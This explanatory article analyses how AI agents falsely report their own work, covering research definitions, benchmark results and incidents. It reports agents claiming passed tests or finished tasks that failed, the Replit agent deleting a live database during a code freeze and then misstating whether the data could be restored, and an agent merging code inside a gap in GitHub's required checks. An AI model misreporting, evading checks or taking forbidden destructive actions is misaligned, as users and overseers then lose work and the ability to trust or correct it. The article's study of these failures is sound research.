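# False reports by AI agents about their own actions, and how they differ from chatbot hallucination

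## Chatbots, agents and the reports they give

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web or sends messages, often over dozens of steps, and then writes the user an account of what it did. Some of these accounts are false. An agent may say that it ran tests or opened files when it didn't, or that it finished a task it left half done. Chatbots also make false statements, called hallucinations, but those are mostly about the world rather than about the chatbot's own work.

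A coding assistant might write both "this library has a function called `parse_dates`" and "I ran all 42 tests and they passed." A user can check the first claim by calling the function or searching the library's documentation, which exists independently of the assistant. The second claim is about an event that took place on one machine at one moment. Running the tests again shows whether they pass now, but not whether the assistant ran them before. A better way to check is to find the log of the commands the assistant issued. Once the log is open, checking takes seconds, perhaps less time than finding the right page of documentation, but a user who never opens it has to rely on the assistant's report.

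### Hallucination

In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Researchers classify hallucinations by what the statement fails to match. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in agents, uses the customary labels. An extrinsic hallucination does not match external, verifiable information, as when a user asks a chatbot how to parse dates and it names a function that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination does not match the model's input, as when a user pastes in the library's manual and asks for a summary, and the summary gives a function the opposite of the behavior the manual describes.

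*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination to work on narrow text-generation tasks. Once models began answering open-ended questions, researchers proposed the terms factuality (whether a statement is true of the world) and faithfulness (whether it matches the input). *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, then returned to the older terms but measured extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treated factuality separately. Under that definition, a model that accurately repeats an error from its training data has produced a falsehood without hallucinating. In ordinary use, "hallucination" alone still means a false statement about the world, and a contradiction of supplied material has to be specified as "intrinsic".

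A tester needs a reliable outside source to catch a false statement about the world, and the extrinsic tasks in *HalluLens* use Wikipedia for much of this checking. The tester can catch an intrinsic hallucination from the conversation alone, because it contains both the answer and the text the answer contradicts. This matters for agents because most of what they work with is text that arrives during the job.

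### The agent loop

The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model.) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The program around the model, which developers call the harness, combines the user's typed instruction with standing rules and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and feeds it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request such as "run this command and return the output". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces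 a message with no tool call, which the user receives as the final report. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the transcript.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. Claude first requests a test run, and the output shows three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and requests a second test run, in which all three tests pass. It writes to the user only after this second run: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

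The report in this example is true, and the output that confirms it appears just above it in the prompt, but the basic loop doesn't compare the two. If the harness finds no tool call in the model's latest message, it returns the message and ends the loop, whether or not the report is true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to such workflows, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Developers can add a check at that point, because Anthropic's kit lets them run their own code when the agent finishes.

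The kit attaches a status label to the end of each run. The label distinguishes runs that ended on their own from runs that crashed or reached their limit on steps or spending, although the documentation describes it as showing whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. If the user had capped the example at two rounds of tool use, the run would have stopped before the edit, with an error label and no final report. A run that fixed nothing but ended with "all three tests pass now" would be labeled a success.

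An agent's work therefore produces an end state, such as a set of changed files, and a message describing it. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, yet every turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The message can fail to match the end state even when the agent has done real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this ensured the tables would exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code split its database instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. All of the chunks began with comments, so none of them ran.

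*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), describes the agent's loop in notation that helps to locate where a report can go wrong. The agent never directly sees the true state of its environment, *s*. At step *t* it has an estimate of that state, called the belief *b*ₜ. It uses the belief and the user's goal to form a plan, and the plan to choose an action *a*ₜ. The environment then moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In the survey's example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and in the other 10% a network delay or system error leaves them on. The agent then receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, which gives only a partial view of the new state, and revises its belief.

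The agent might report "I turned off the lights" when they are still on. If it received only an acknowledgment that the command was sent, the report fits everything the agent received, and only checking the lights would reveal the error. If it received an error message but reported success anyway, the transcript alone shows that the report is wrong.

### What the user sees

The transcript differs a good deal from what the user sees on screen. Anthropic's *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する* ("Exploring the context window") simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and marks how much of each step appears in the user's terminal. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

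| Step | What the model receives or writes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read the main source file | 2,400 tokens of code | "Read auth.ts" |
| Search the code for a term | 600 tokens of results | That the search ran |
| Edit the file | The change | The change, in full |
| Run the tests | 1,200 tokens of output | A notice and the number of passes |
| Delegate research to a second agent | A 420-token summary of 6,100 tokens of files | A brief notice |
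| Write the final report | "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." | The same text, in full |

The user sees everything the model writes, but only about a line of most tool output. Someone watching this terminal would still have a fair chance of catching a false "all tests pass", because the count of passes appears just above it. A false claim about a file is harder to catch, because a notice that the agent read `auth.ts` doesn't show whether it read the part that mattered. For the delegated research, even the main agent has only a report to rely on, because it receives only the second agent's final message.

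When the prompt in a long session nears the largest size the model can handle, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The model then no longer has the original tool outputs from that part, so an agent that reports in the afternoon on tests it ran that morning may be working from a summary of them.

The record of what the agent did still exists. Claude Code writes its transcripts to the user's disk, and Anthropic lists a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O, that opens a detailed view of every tool call, including calls that the terminal otherwise shortens to something like "Called slack 3 times". But many users have no occasion to open this view. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action, some hand over a task and come back later to a report, and the report often becomes the primary account of what changed.

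### A complaint about AutoGPT

The best-known public version of the complaint comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. He made it in response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, describes OpenClaw as a program that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it has access to the user's whole digital life, and it connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Someone who directs an agent through a chat app on their phone probably sees even less of its work than a programmer at a terminal does.

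In an essay for the magazine UnHerd, Marcus (2026) compared OpenClaw with AutoGPT, an earlier program that split a goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. He wrote that AutoGPT tended to report completing tasks that it had not really completed, and he expected the same of OpenClaw. (The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023; the essay wrongly credits it to OpenAI and dates it to late 2023.) Marcus adapted the essay from his post *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, which contains the same remark. His main worry in both pieces was security, and he gave no cases or counts of false reports for either program, so the remark is weak evidence. But users of agents had already run into the problem, most famously in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then gave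 a false account of whether the data could be restored.

Marcus treats false reports of completed work as hallucination, reasoning that agents run on language models, language models hallucinate, and so agents will report work they have not done. Some of the research fits that view. Zhang and colleagues extend the word "hallucination" to any action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of its own steps, or what it can observe. In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's and failed. Although the screen still showed Mike's chat, the agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike. Their definition covers an agent's next action rather than its final report, but a report that Mark had received his message would have come from the same mistake. A false final report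 can also meet the definition of intrinsic hallucination, because the harness puts every tool result into the prompt. Unless compaction has removed those results, a report that contradicts them contradicts material the model was given.

Others see a larger difference between chatbots' errors and agents'. Lin and colleagues still call agents' errors hallucinations but deny that they are merely "linguistic errors", since they can arise at any stage of the work, spread through later steps and do damage outside the conversation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) treats a false claim of completed work as related to hallucination rather than a case of it, because a hallucination is judged against the input or knowledge of the world, and a false claim of work against the agent's own tool records. The distinction is not sharp,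 since those records are themselves part of the input. Still, a user who pastes in a manual can reread it, whereas the tool records describe events that the agent brought about and the user may never have watched. Critics conclude that a false report takes away the user's easiest check. One reply is that actions leave logs, and a log can settle a dispute faster than an encyclopedia can. It remains unclear whether a false report is a different kind of failure or a form of hallucination in a new setting.

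## What counts as a misreport

A misreport is a false or misleading statement by an AI agent about what it did, how much of the job it covered, or how the work turned out. The definition leaves out the cause because the same false sentence misleads the user equally whether the agent lost track of a failed test or its training rewarded confident summaries. Researchers who count misreports use narrower definitions, because they need a record to compare each report with and a rule for deciding when the two disagree.

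### Two working definitions

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, reduce the comparison to two yes-or-no judgments. (MCAIR is a system that monitors an agent at work and prompts it to correct a report that looks unfaithful.) Write *x* for the user's instruction, τ for the agent's recorded steps and *R* for its final report. The execution value, φ_exec(*x*, τ), is 1 if the recorded steps support the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 if they don't. The report value, φ_report(*x*, *R*), is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in its report that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise. A run is faithful when the two values match, and unfaithful when

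φ_exec(*x*, τ) < φ_report(*x*, *R*).

Since both values are 0 or 1, the inequality holds only when the steps don't support completion and the agent claims it anyway.

Suppose a user asks for last year's total from `sales.csv`. The agent cannot open the file, so it finds an older copy and adds up its figures. The execution value is 0 because the agent did not do what the user asked. If it gives the total without comment, the report value is 1 and the run is unfaithful. If it explains that it could not open the file and used an older copy, the report value is 0 and the run is faithful, even though the user still lacks the right number. The definition does not cover an agent that finishes the job but doesn't claim to have finished. Xu and colleagues also drop the word "deception", which earlier researchers used for the same behavior, because a mismatch between a report and a record is not evidence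 of intent.

The formula produces one result for the whole task, so it can miss a false sentence in the report. Suppose an agent fixes a bug as asked and falsely adds that it also ran the full test suite. If the user never asked for tests, both values are 1. If an agent admits failure but blames a server it never contacted, both values are 0. The formula counts both runs as faithful even though each report contains a false statement.

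Smyth and colleagues focus more on individual statements. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent overclaims when it asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. The tester doesn't have to infer the agent's intent or judge the quality of its work. For example, an agent that reads only 30 of the 40 files in a folder but reports reading all 40 has overclaimed, even if it found every bug in those 30, while an agent that reads all 40 and misses every bug has not.

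Smyth and colleagues use a lenient test of whether an agent read a file. They count a file as "touched" if at least one line that appears in no other file reached the agent's context, whether the agent opened the file or found the line through a search. They did not want to penalize selective searching, which an agent may have good reason to do. As a result, an agent can see one such line from each file and claim to have read them all in full without being counted as misreporting.

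The two definitions also differ on untested claims. Suppose an agent edits a file, runs nothing and writes "the bug is fixed" when the bug is still there. No evidence in its context contradicts the claim, so the agent has not overclaimed by OverclaimBench's wording. Xu and colleagues require the recorded steps to support completion, and an untested edit arguably doesn't. Under the broad definition, the statement is a misreport because it is false. That seems right from the user's side, since the bug is still there either way, but it means some misreports are honest mistakes.

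### Actions, extent, results and motives

A single sentence in a final report can bundle several claims, and different evidence settles each of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I ran the tests" | A matching tool call in the transcript |
| Extent | "I read every file" | The transcript, set against a list of the files |
| Result | "The bug is fixed" | The end state, usually through a fresh test |
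| Motive | "I panicked" | Neither the transcript nor the end state |

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) use labels in *Agent-Diff* that partly match these. They gave agents office tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and scored each run by comparing the service's database before and after. They had a second model label the errors in a sample of transcripts. "Action hallucination" is claiming to have done something that doesn't appear in the transcript. "Outcome hallucination" is claiming the task is complete despite evidence that it isn't. Another label, "capability hallucination", is for inventing a feature of a tool, which is a mistake about the world rather than the agent's own work.

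In one of their runs, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to create a Box "hub" (a shared set of files) called Model Evaluations and add the evaluation files from a folder. It had no documentation for the commands that let programs manage hubs, which Box had introduced only in July 2025. It found the folder and its eight files, then tried to put them in a "collection", a different Box feature, and got an empty response. When it listed the existing collections, it found only one, Favorites, and noted that this was not Model Evaluations. In its final summary, it nevertheless wrote that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result.

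Each part of that summary is false. The agent never sent a request to create a hub, so "created" is a false claim about an action. It did send a request meant to file the documents, so "added" misstates only the result. It also ran a check, but the check gave no sign of success. When the documentation was in its prompt, the same model created the hub, added the files, listed the contents to confirm they were there, and reported all this truthfully.

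Another of their runs shows why a definition should leave out the cause. An agent using gpt-oss-120b planned to delete a calendar called "Old Courier Shifts", skipped the deletion but carried out the rest of its plan, and reported everything complete. Pysklo and colleagues classify this run as a reasoning failure and the Box run as hallucination. Their instructions to the labeling model distinguish an agent that forgets from one that invents. This distinction could help an engineer fix the agent. But the user received a false claim of completion in both cases, and a transcript often doesn't show whether the agent forgot or invented.

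### Overlap with hallucination

The word "hallucination" in these labels reflects a disagreement about classification. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that all existing definitions of hallucination share the same structure, and that false claims about an agent's own actions fit it too.

On their account, an evaluator first specifies a reference world, *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*). Here *S* is a set of possible states of affairs, *H* a set of possible interaction histories, including instructions, dialogue and logs, and *R* a set of rules about which combinations are admissible. The evaluator also specifies which part of this world the model can see, and a conflict policy, *P*, for deciding which source wins when sources disagree. A truth function *T* then marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims that a user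 can find in the output *y*, given in response to an input *x*, the model hallucinates when

∃ *c* ∈ *C*(*y*) such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

One claim that is false in the reference world is enough to count as a hallucination. For a question about the Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference world is the official record, so a model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 winner hallucinates, because Jon Fosse won. For an agent on a website, the reference world includes the page and the history of what the agent did there. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent hallucinates if it claims to have clicked a button that does not exist.

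Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, only for wrong actions that stem from fabricated or misperceived context. By their definition, an agent hallucinates if it clicks a nonexistent button, but not if it opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software. They list the loss of earlier history from a limited context window as a cause of wrong actions that aren't hallucinations. So if an agent misreported a morning's tests because the harness had since replaced the output with a poor summary, that probably wouldn't count as hallucination under their definition.

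Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, partly because a tester checks an overclaim against the agent's tool records. But those records are part of the model's input, so this criterion does not separate an overclaim from an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the input. Some misreports also contradict nothing in the context. For example, an agent may wrongly report that the lights are off when it has received only an acknowledgment of its command.

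Two differences remain. The first, which Smyth and colleagues also mention, is that an overclaim is about the agent's own actions. The second is what a gap in the record proves. A function missing from a pasted manual may still exist, because manuals are rarely complete, but if a complete transcript contains no command that runs the tests, the agent did not run them. "I ran the tests" can therefore be provably false even though no line in the transcript contradicts it. This holds only for actions that pass through the harness, since a script that the agent launches may do things that no tool call records. Liu and colleagues can preserve this difference in their scheme by adding a rule to *R* that the log is complete.

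Liu and colleagues' formula counts any false claim that a user can observe as a hallucination. Elsewhere, however, they reserve the term for errors in a model's picture of the world and exclude errors of incentive, where a model may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Suppose an agent's internal state correctly represents that three tests failed, but the agent writes "all tests pass" because training rewarded reports of success. This is a hallucination under the formula, but the exclusion rules it out. To apply the exclusion, an evaluator would need to know why the agent wrote the sentence.

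The simplest approach is to let "misreport" and "hallucination" overlap. A misreport is defined by its subject, and a hallucination by its mismatch with some reference or, on stricter accounts, by its cause. If an agent writes "All tests pass" below output that shows three failures, the statement can be both a misreport and a hallucination.

### The Replit incident, claim by claim

The agent in the best-known misreporting case made several kinds of claim, though most retellings treat them as one long lie. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent about 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want in plain language. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Lemkin, who posted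 about the project on X, found on the ninth day that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's posts and screenshots of parts of his chat with the agent. The Stack notes that he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders can therefore compare the agent's statements with what happened later, but not with its transcript.

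A unit test checks one small part of a program. Lemkin first accused the agent of lying about one before the deletion. On July 17, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he wrote that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lying about a unit test. The next day, in his thread about the deletion, quoted in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), he wrote that it "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed". He said he caught this when a batch process failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

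The agent's claim that the tests passed is the clearest candidate for a misreport in the affair, but the posts don't establish which kind. The agent may never have run the tests, which would make the claim false about an action. It may have run them and seen them fail, which would make the claim false about a result. Or the tests may have passed on fake data, which would make the claim true but useless to Lemkin. A log of the agent's commands would probably have shown which of these happened.

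Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent "hid and lied about" deleting the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he said there would be hell to pay "if" Replit had deleted it since his last session. He may therefore have noticed the loss before the agent admitted to it, which would make the agent's silence until then an omission. But in the exchange that news outlets quote from his screenshots, the agent admits the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission, and it answered that it had. He may have seen an earlier denial, but the quoted messages don't include one.

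A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved version. In a post reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had "destroyed all database versions" and that Replit's rollback did not support databases. He then tried the rollback, and it worked.

The first of these was a false claim about Replit's platform, not about anything the agent had done, so it was an ordinary hallucination of the kind a chatbot might produce when asked about Replit's features. Lemkin could have checked it against Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, which explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which could plausibly explain this kind of error.

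The claim "Destroyed all database versions" was different, because it described the result of the agent's own act. It was a misreport that made the agent look worse than it was. Neither working definition covers it well, since both concern agents that claim too much success. SaaStr writes that the false information nearly prevented the recovery of the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. Taken literally, his remark conflicts with Masad's confirmation, so he presumably meant that the data was not gone for good.

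When Lemkin pressed the agent for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to Fortune, it panicked in response to empty database queries. A log could in principle show whether queries came back empty and which command came next, but not whether the agent panicked. Nor could a log show whether the agent intended to deceive. In a LinkedIn video recorded in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said, "It finally admitted it lied on purpose". In both cases a language model was answering a user who had just accused it of wrongdoing, so its replies are poor evidence of why it had acted as it did hours earlier. A claim about motive, whether true or false, therefore does not count as a misreport unless it also asserts something about an action, its extent or its result.

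Later accounts rearranged these events into a neater story. SFist (2025) presents the fabrications as a cover-up after the deletion, although Lemkin had complained about fake data and fake reports the day before the deletion. OODA Loop's *AI coding assistant lies, invents 4,000 fake users* links the deletion to the creation of 4,000 fictional records, but The Register lists the records as a separate error, which Lemkin described in the LinkedIn video. Gil's headline, *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, refers to the codebase, whereas Lemkin's posts refer to the database. Athrappully's article repeats the agent's own error by saying that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, but his post attributes the recovery to the rollback.

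These corrections leave an unauthorized deletion that Replit confirmed, two false statements (one about the platform and one about the extent of the damage), and a credible but incomplete account of false test reports.

### Hard cases

Sometimes an agent runs the tests, the tests pass, and the work is still not usable. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a manual review of 15 code changes written by agents. None was ready to merge into the project's main code. Even those that passed the human-written tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of a person's work on average. An agent that wrote "all tests pass" about one of the passing changes would have told the truth. "Ready to merge" would have been a false claim about the result, and whether "done" was false would depend on what the user had asked for. Accurately reporting that weak tests passed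 is not a misreport, but a user can easily take that true claim about an action as proof of a result.

In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, the programmer Meiklejohn (2026) describes how Claude avoided a project's automatic checks on GitHub, a site where programmers share and combine code. GitHub takes a few seconds to register these checks as required, and Claude began merging its changes within that gap. Meiklejohn noticed because changes appeared as merged with no checks passed and none failed. This would have misled a colleague who assumed that merged code had passed its checks, even if Claude said nothing false. It was a serious evasion, but it counts as a misreport only if Claude also claimed that the checks had passed.

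Omissions are harder to classify because every useful report leaves things out. An omission counts as a misreport if the agent doesn't mention that it left part of the requested work undone. If a user asks for a review of 40 files and the agent reads 30, a report that lists five bugs and doesn't mention the ten unread files may contain only true sentences. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission and reserve "overclaim" for an explicit false claim, but group both as "misleading". Their prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review, so a report that didn't mention a gap also failed to answer part of the request. Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion with the phrase "strongly implies". If the user hadn't asked for full coverage, reading only some of the files might be a sensible way to do the job, and the report wouldn't need to mention the rest.

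Sometimes the false claim starts with a subagent. A main agent may delegate reading to a subagent that reads 12 files but reports 20, then tell the user that the review covered all 20. The main agent's context contains only the subagent's summary, which doesn't contradict the claim, so it has not overclaimed under OverclaimBench's written definition. In practice, Smyth and colleagues add the subagents' tool records to the transcript before judging a run, so the benchmark would count the claim as false. That verdict fits the user's position better, because the user dealt with one system and got one report. The main agent could have avoided the misreport by attributing the figure to the subagent or checking it. Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

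Finally, a chatbot with no tools may claim to have run some code, as the research group Transluce found with an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. Strictly, this is not a misreport, because a chatbot without tools is not an agent. But the claim is false in the same way as an agent's "I ran the tests" when the transcript shows no test command, and Pysklo and colleagues' term "action hallucination" would cover both. Chatbots can therefore make false claims about their own actions, and agents can make false claims about the world, as the Replit agent did. The chatbot's claim is also easier to refute, because a user who knows it can't run code doesn't need to check a log.

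## Whether the user loses the cheapest check

A programmer who gets code from a chatbot has an easy way to find out whether it works, which is to run it. Critics of agents argue that handing this job to the agent takes the check away and leaves the programmer with the agent's word. Their argument has four premises:

1. A user can check a false statement about the world without the model's help, and can check code by running it.
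2. An agent runs the code itself.
3. The user learns how that went from the agent's report.
4. Agents also report failed work as success, so the report cannot reveal the failure.

If all four premises hold, a misreport is worse than a hallucination because it takes away the user's easiest way to find the error. The first two premises come mostly from people who like these tools.

### The free fact check

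Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, responded to programmers who had lost faith in language models after one invented a function or a whole software library. He thought this was a poor reason to give up on the models, because with code "you get a powerful form of fact checking for free." An invented function causes an error the first time anyone runs the code, and the programmer can then fix it or paste the error back to the model. Prose has no similar check, so a reader needs a critical eye and some skill at checking facts.

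When a chatbot invents a function, the programmer finds out by running the code, which they were going to do anyway. They don't have to suspect the function first, whereas someone verifying a legal citation has to decide to look it up.

Willison made this claim only about invented names. He thought the real risk was mistakes that cause no immediate error, and he warned that even a thorough set of automated tests cannot prove that code does the right thing. Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion. If a model gets the most easily checked things wrong, it will certainly get subtler things wrong too, so it is sensible for a programmer to lose confidence sharply at the first invented function. The two disagree about how much to trust the tools, but they agree that running code exposes some errors at once and leaves others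 in place.

Agents run the code for the user. *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, an essay on the website of the software company Fly.io, calls hallucination more or less a solved problem for programmers for this reason. If the model invents a function, the agent compiles the code, gets an error, feeds it back to the model and tries again. The essay advises readers not to watch the log of this process, and praises a code editor that lets them do something else until it notifies them that the agent is done. The advice is reasonable for this kind of error, because the invented function never reaches the user, who loses nothing by letting the agent do the checking.

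The optimists' case assumes that the error shows up when the code runs. Osmani's *Hallucination* describes agents' self-correction as only partial, because some errors trigger no existing test and some wrong assumptions happen to give the right output on the test cases. The optimists' case also assumes that the agent runs the check, and runs it on the current version of the work. Meiklejohn's *Babysitting the Agent* (2026) reports that an agent building a social app claimed the tests had passed when the latest run was an old one from a different branch (a separate line of work on the same code).

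The optimists also assume that the agent acts on what it finds. A compiler error more or less forces it to, because the program won't build until the error is fixed, but many failures don't stop the agent from continuing. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents on controlling robots, where an agent can carry on after a task has failed. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex 70.9%, although the final camera images available to the agents often showed the failure.

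As for the third premise, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its report covers by comparing the final message with the log of tool calls in thousands of real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. They also asked a model to reconstruct, from the report alone, what kinds of action the agent had taken. Its reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 against the log, where 1 is a perfect match.

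A report has to be shorter than the log, and users wouldn't read 59 claims. But about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich consider these the claims that readers most need to check and the hardest to confirm directly from a log of actions. The share of actions left out of the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so users can't identify bad work by how much a report omits.

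### What a report of success is worth

The fourth premise is a matter of degree, and a little probability shows how much depends on it. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails, and *f* the share of those failures that it reports as success. Assume that it always reports its real successes as successes. Then out of all tasks, a share 1 − *p* are real successes and a share *pf* are failures that the agent reports as successes. The chance that a reported success is real is

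P(success | reported success) = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *pf*).

Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100. If it admits every failure (*f* = 0), every reported success is real. If it reports half of its failures as successes (*f* = 0.5), the user gets 90 reports of success, of which 80 (89%) are real. If it never admits failure (*f* = 1), the user gets 100 reports of success, of which 80 are real. The user would have given each task an 80% chance of success before reading the report, so the report adds no information.

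The same relation is simpler in odds. Before the report, the odds that the work succeeded are (1 − *p*) to *p*, here 4 to 1. A report of success multiplies them by 1/*f*. The odds become 8 to 1 if *f* is 0.5 and 40 to 1 if *f* is 0.1, and they stay at 4 to 1 if *f* is 1. Reports can therefore be mostly true without being informative. An agent that fails 2% of its tasks and always reports success will give true reports 98% of the time, but only because it rarely fails. The user would do just as well to assume success without reading the reports.

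An independent developer's experiment with a browser agent gave *f* = 1. The developer ran each of two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times on each of four small web tasks, for 160 runs in all. After the agent stopped, a program checked the state of the page against a success condition that the developer had fixed beforehand and never shown to the agent. The agent never reported that it had failed. It succeeded in 64 runs, failed but reported success in 91, and used up its allowed steps without reaching a conclusion in the other 5.

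Excluding the 5 unfinished runs, the agent failed 59% of the time, and 41% of its reported successes were real, as the formula gives for *f* = 1. The task predicted success far better than the agent's report did. All 40 attempts to log in to a website worked, while 77 of the 80 attempts at two other tasks failed. The agent reported success in all 120 of those runs.

These numbers are weak evidence on their own. One person designed, ran and scored the experiment, and both models were much smaller than the leading ones. In a separate set of runs, the developer broke the session halfway through by clearing the site's cookies and reloading the page, which brought back the login screen. Mistral Small then reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, so *f* fell from 1 to about 0.1 when the failure was conspicuous. This suggests that *f* depends on the task and how obvious the failure is, as well as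 on the model.

Larger samples usually put it below 1. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by agents from eight model families. In the airline tasks, the agents failed 22% of the time and reported 45% of those failures as success. By the formula, a claimed success was real about 89% of the time, while someone who assumed success without reading the report would have been right 78% of the time. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the state of things independently, the agents failed 11% of the time and reported only 3% of those failures as success. A claimed success was therefore real more than 99% of the time. Advani suspects that the customer's ability to verify explains the difference, but wants more environments of this kind before calling it the cause.

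The software around the model can also set the value of *f*. In another benchmark that Advani used, agents finish by writing a status field to a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success", whatever had happened, so users could learn nothing from that field. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) shows that software can also make claims more reliable, in a test of agents that design three-dimensional parts. Agents working in a single pass claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64.1% of those claims were right. When agents had to measure the part first, they claimed to be done in about 81% of attempts, and 96.0% of those claims were right.

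So "the report cannot reveal the failure" is true only of agents that never admit failure. More often the report is evidence, but its reliability varies, and for leading agents the rate of false reports differs widely from one task to another. A user who doesn't know *f* for the task at hand can't tell how far to trust the report.

### Actions leave records

The strongest objection to the argument is that, even if an agent's report is worthless, the user has other evidence in the records the agent's actions leave. The table compares two claims a chatbot might make with three an agent might make about its own work.

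| False claim | Who holds the evidence | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| A legal citation | Courts and legal databases | Minutes to find the case and read the passage, and sometimes a subscription |
| A function that doesn't exist | Anyone who installs the library | Seconds, and no extra effort for someone about to run the code |
| "All tests pass" | The user, in the log and in the tests themselves | Seconds to find the output in the log, or the length of a fresh test run |
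| "I read all 60 files" | Whoever has the transcript | Minutes to compare the files opened with the folder's contents, or seconds with a script |
| "I emailed the supplier" | The user, in the mail account, and the supplier | Seconds to open the folder of sent mail |

The citation is probably the slowest item in the table to check, because someone has to confirm that the case exists and then read it to see whether it supports the point. A user with the right window open could refute all three of the agent's claims in less time than a lawyer would need to check the citation.

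Anyone can look up a court decision or try to install a library that a chatbot mentions, but the evidence about an agent's work is private. A client who receives a forwarded message saying that all tests pass has no evidence to inspect.

The claims also differ in whether the user discovers the falsehood without checking. A call to a nonexistent function breaks the program as soon as that line runs. The user may discover an unsent email weeks later, when the supplier hasn't answered. A skipped file may never come to light, because reading a file doesn't change it, and if the missed bug causes no trouble for a year, nobody will connect it with the review. Willison's check takes no extra effort because the error appears when the code runs, but users have to look for most misreports, even if looking doesn't take long.

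### What each record can settle

The records available to users contain different information, so a user who checks the wrong one may become more confident in a false report.

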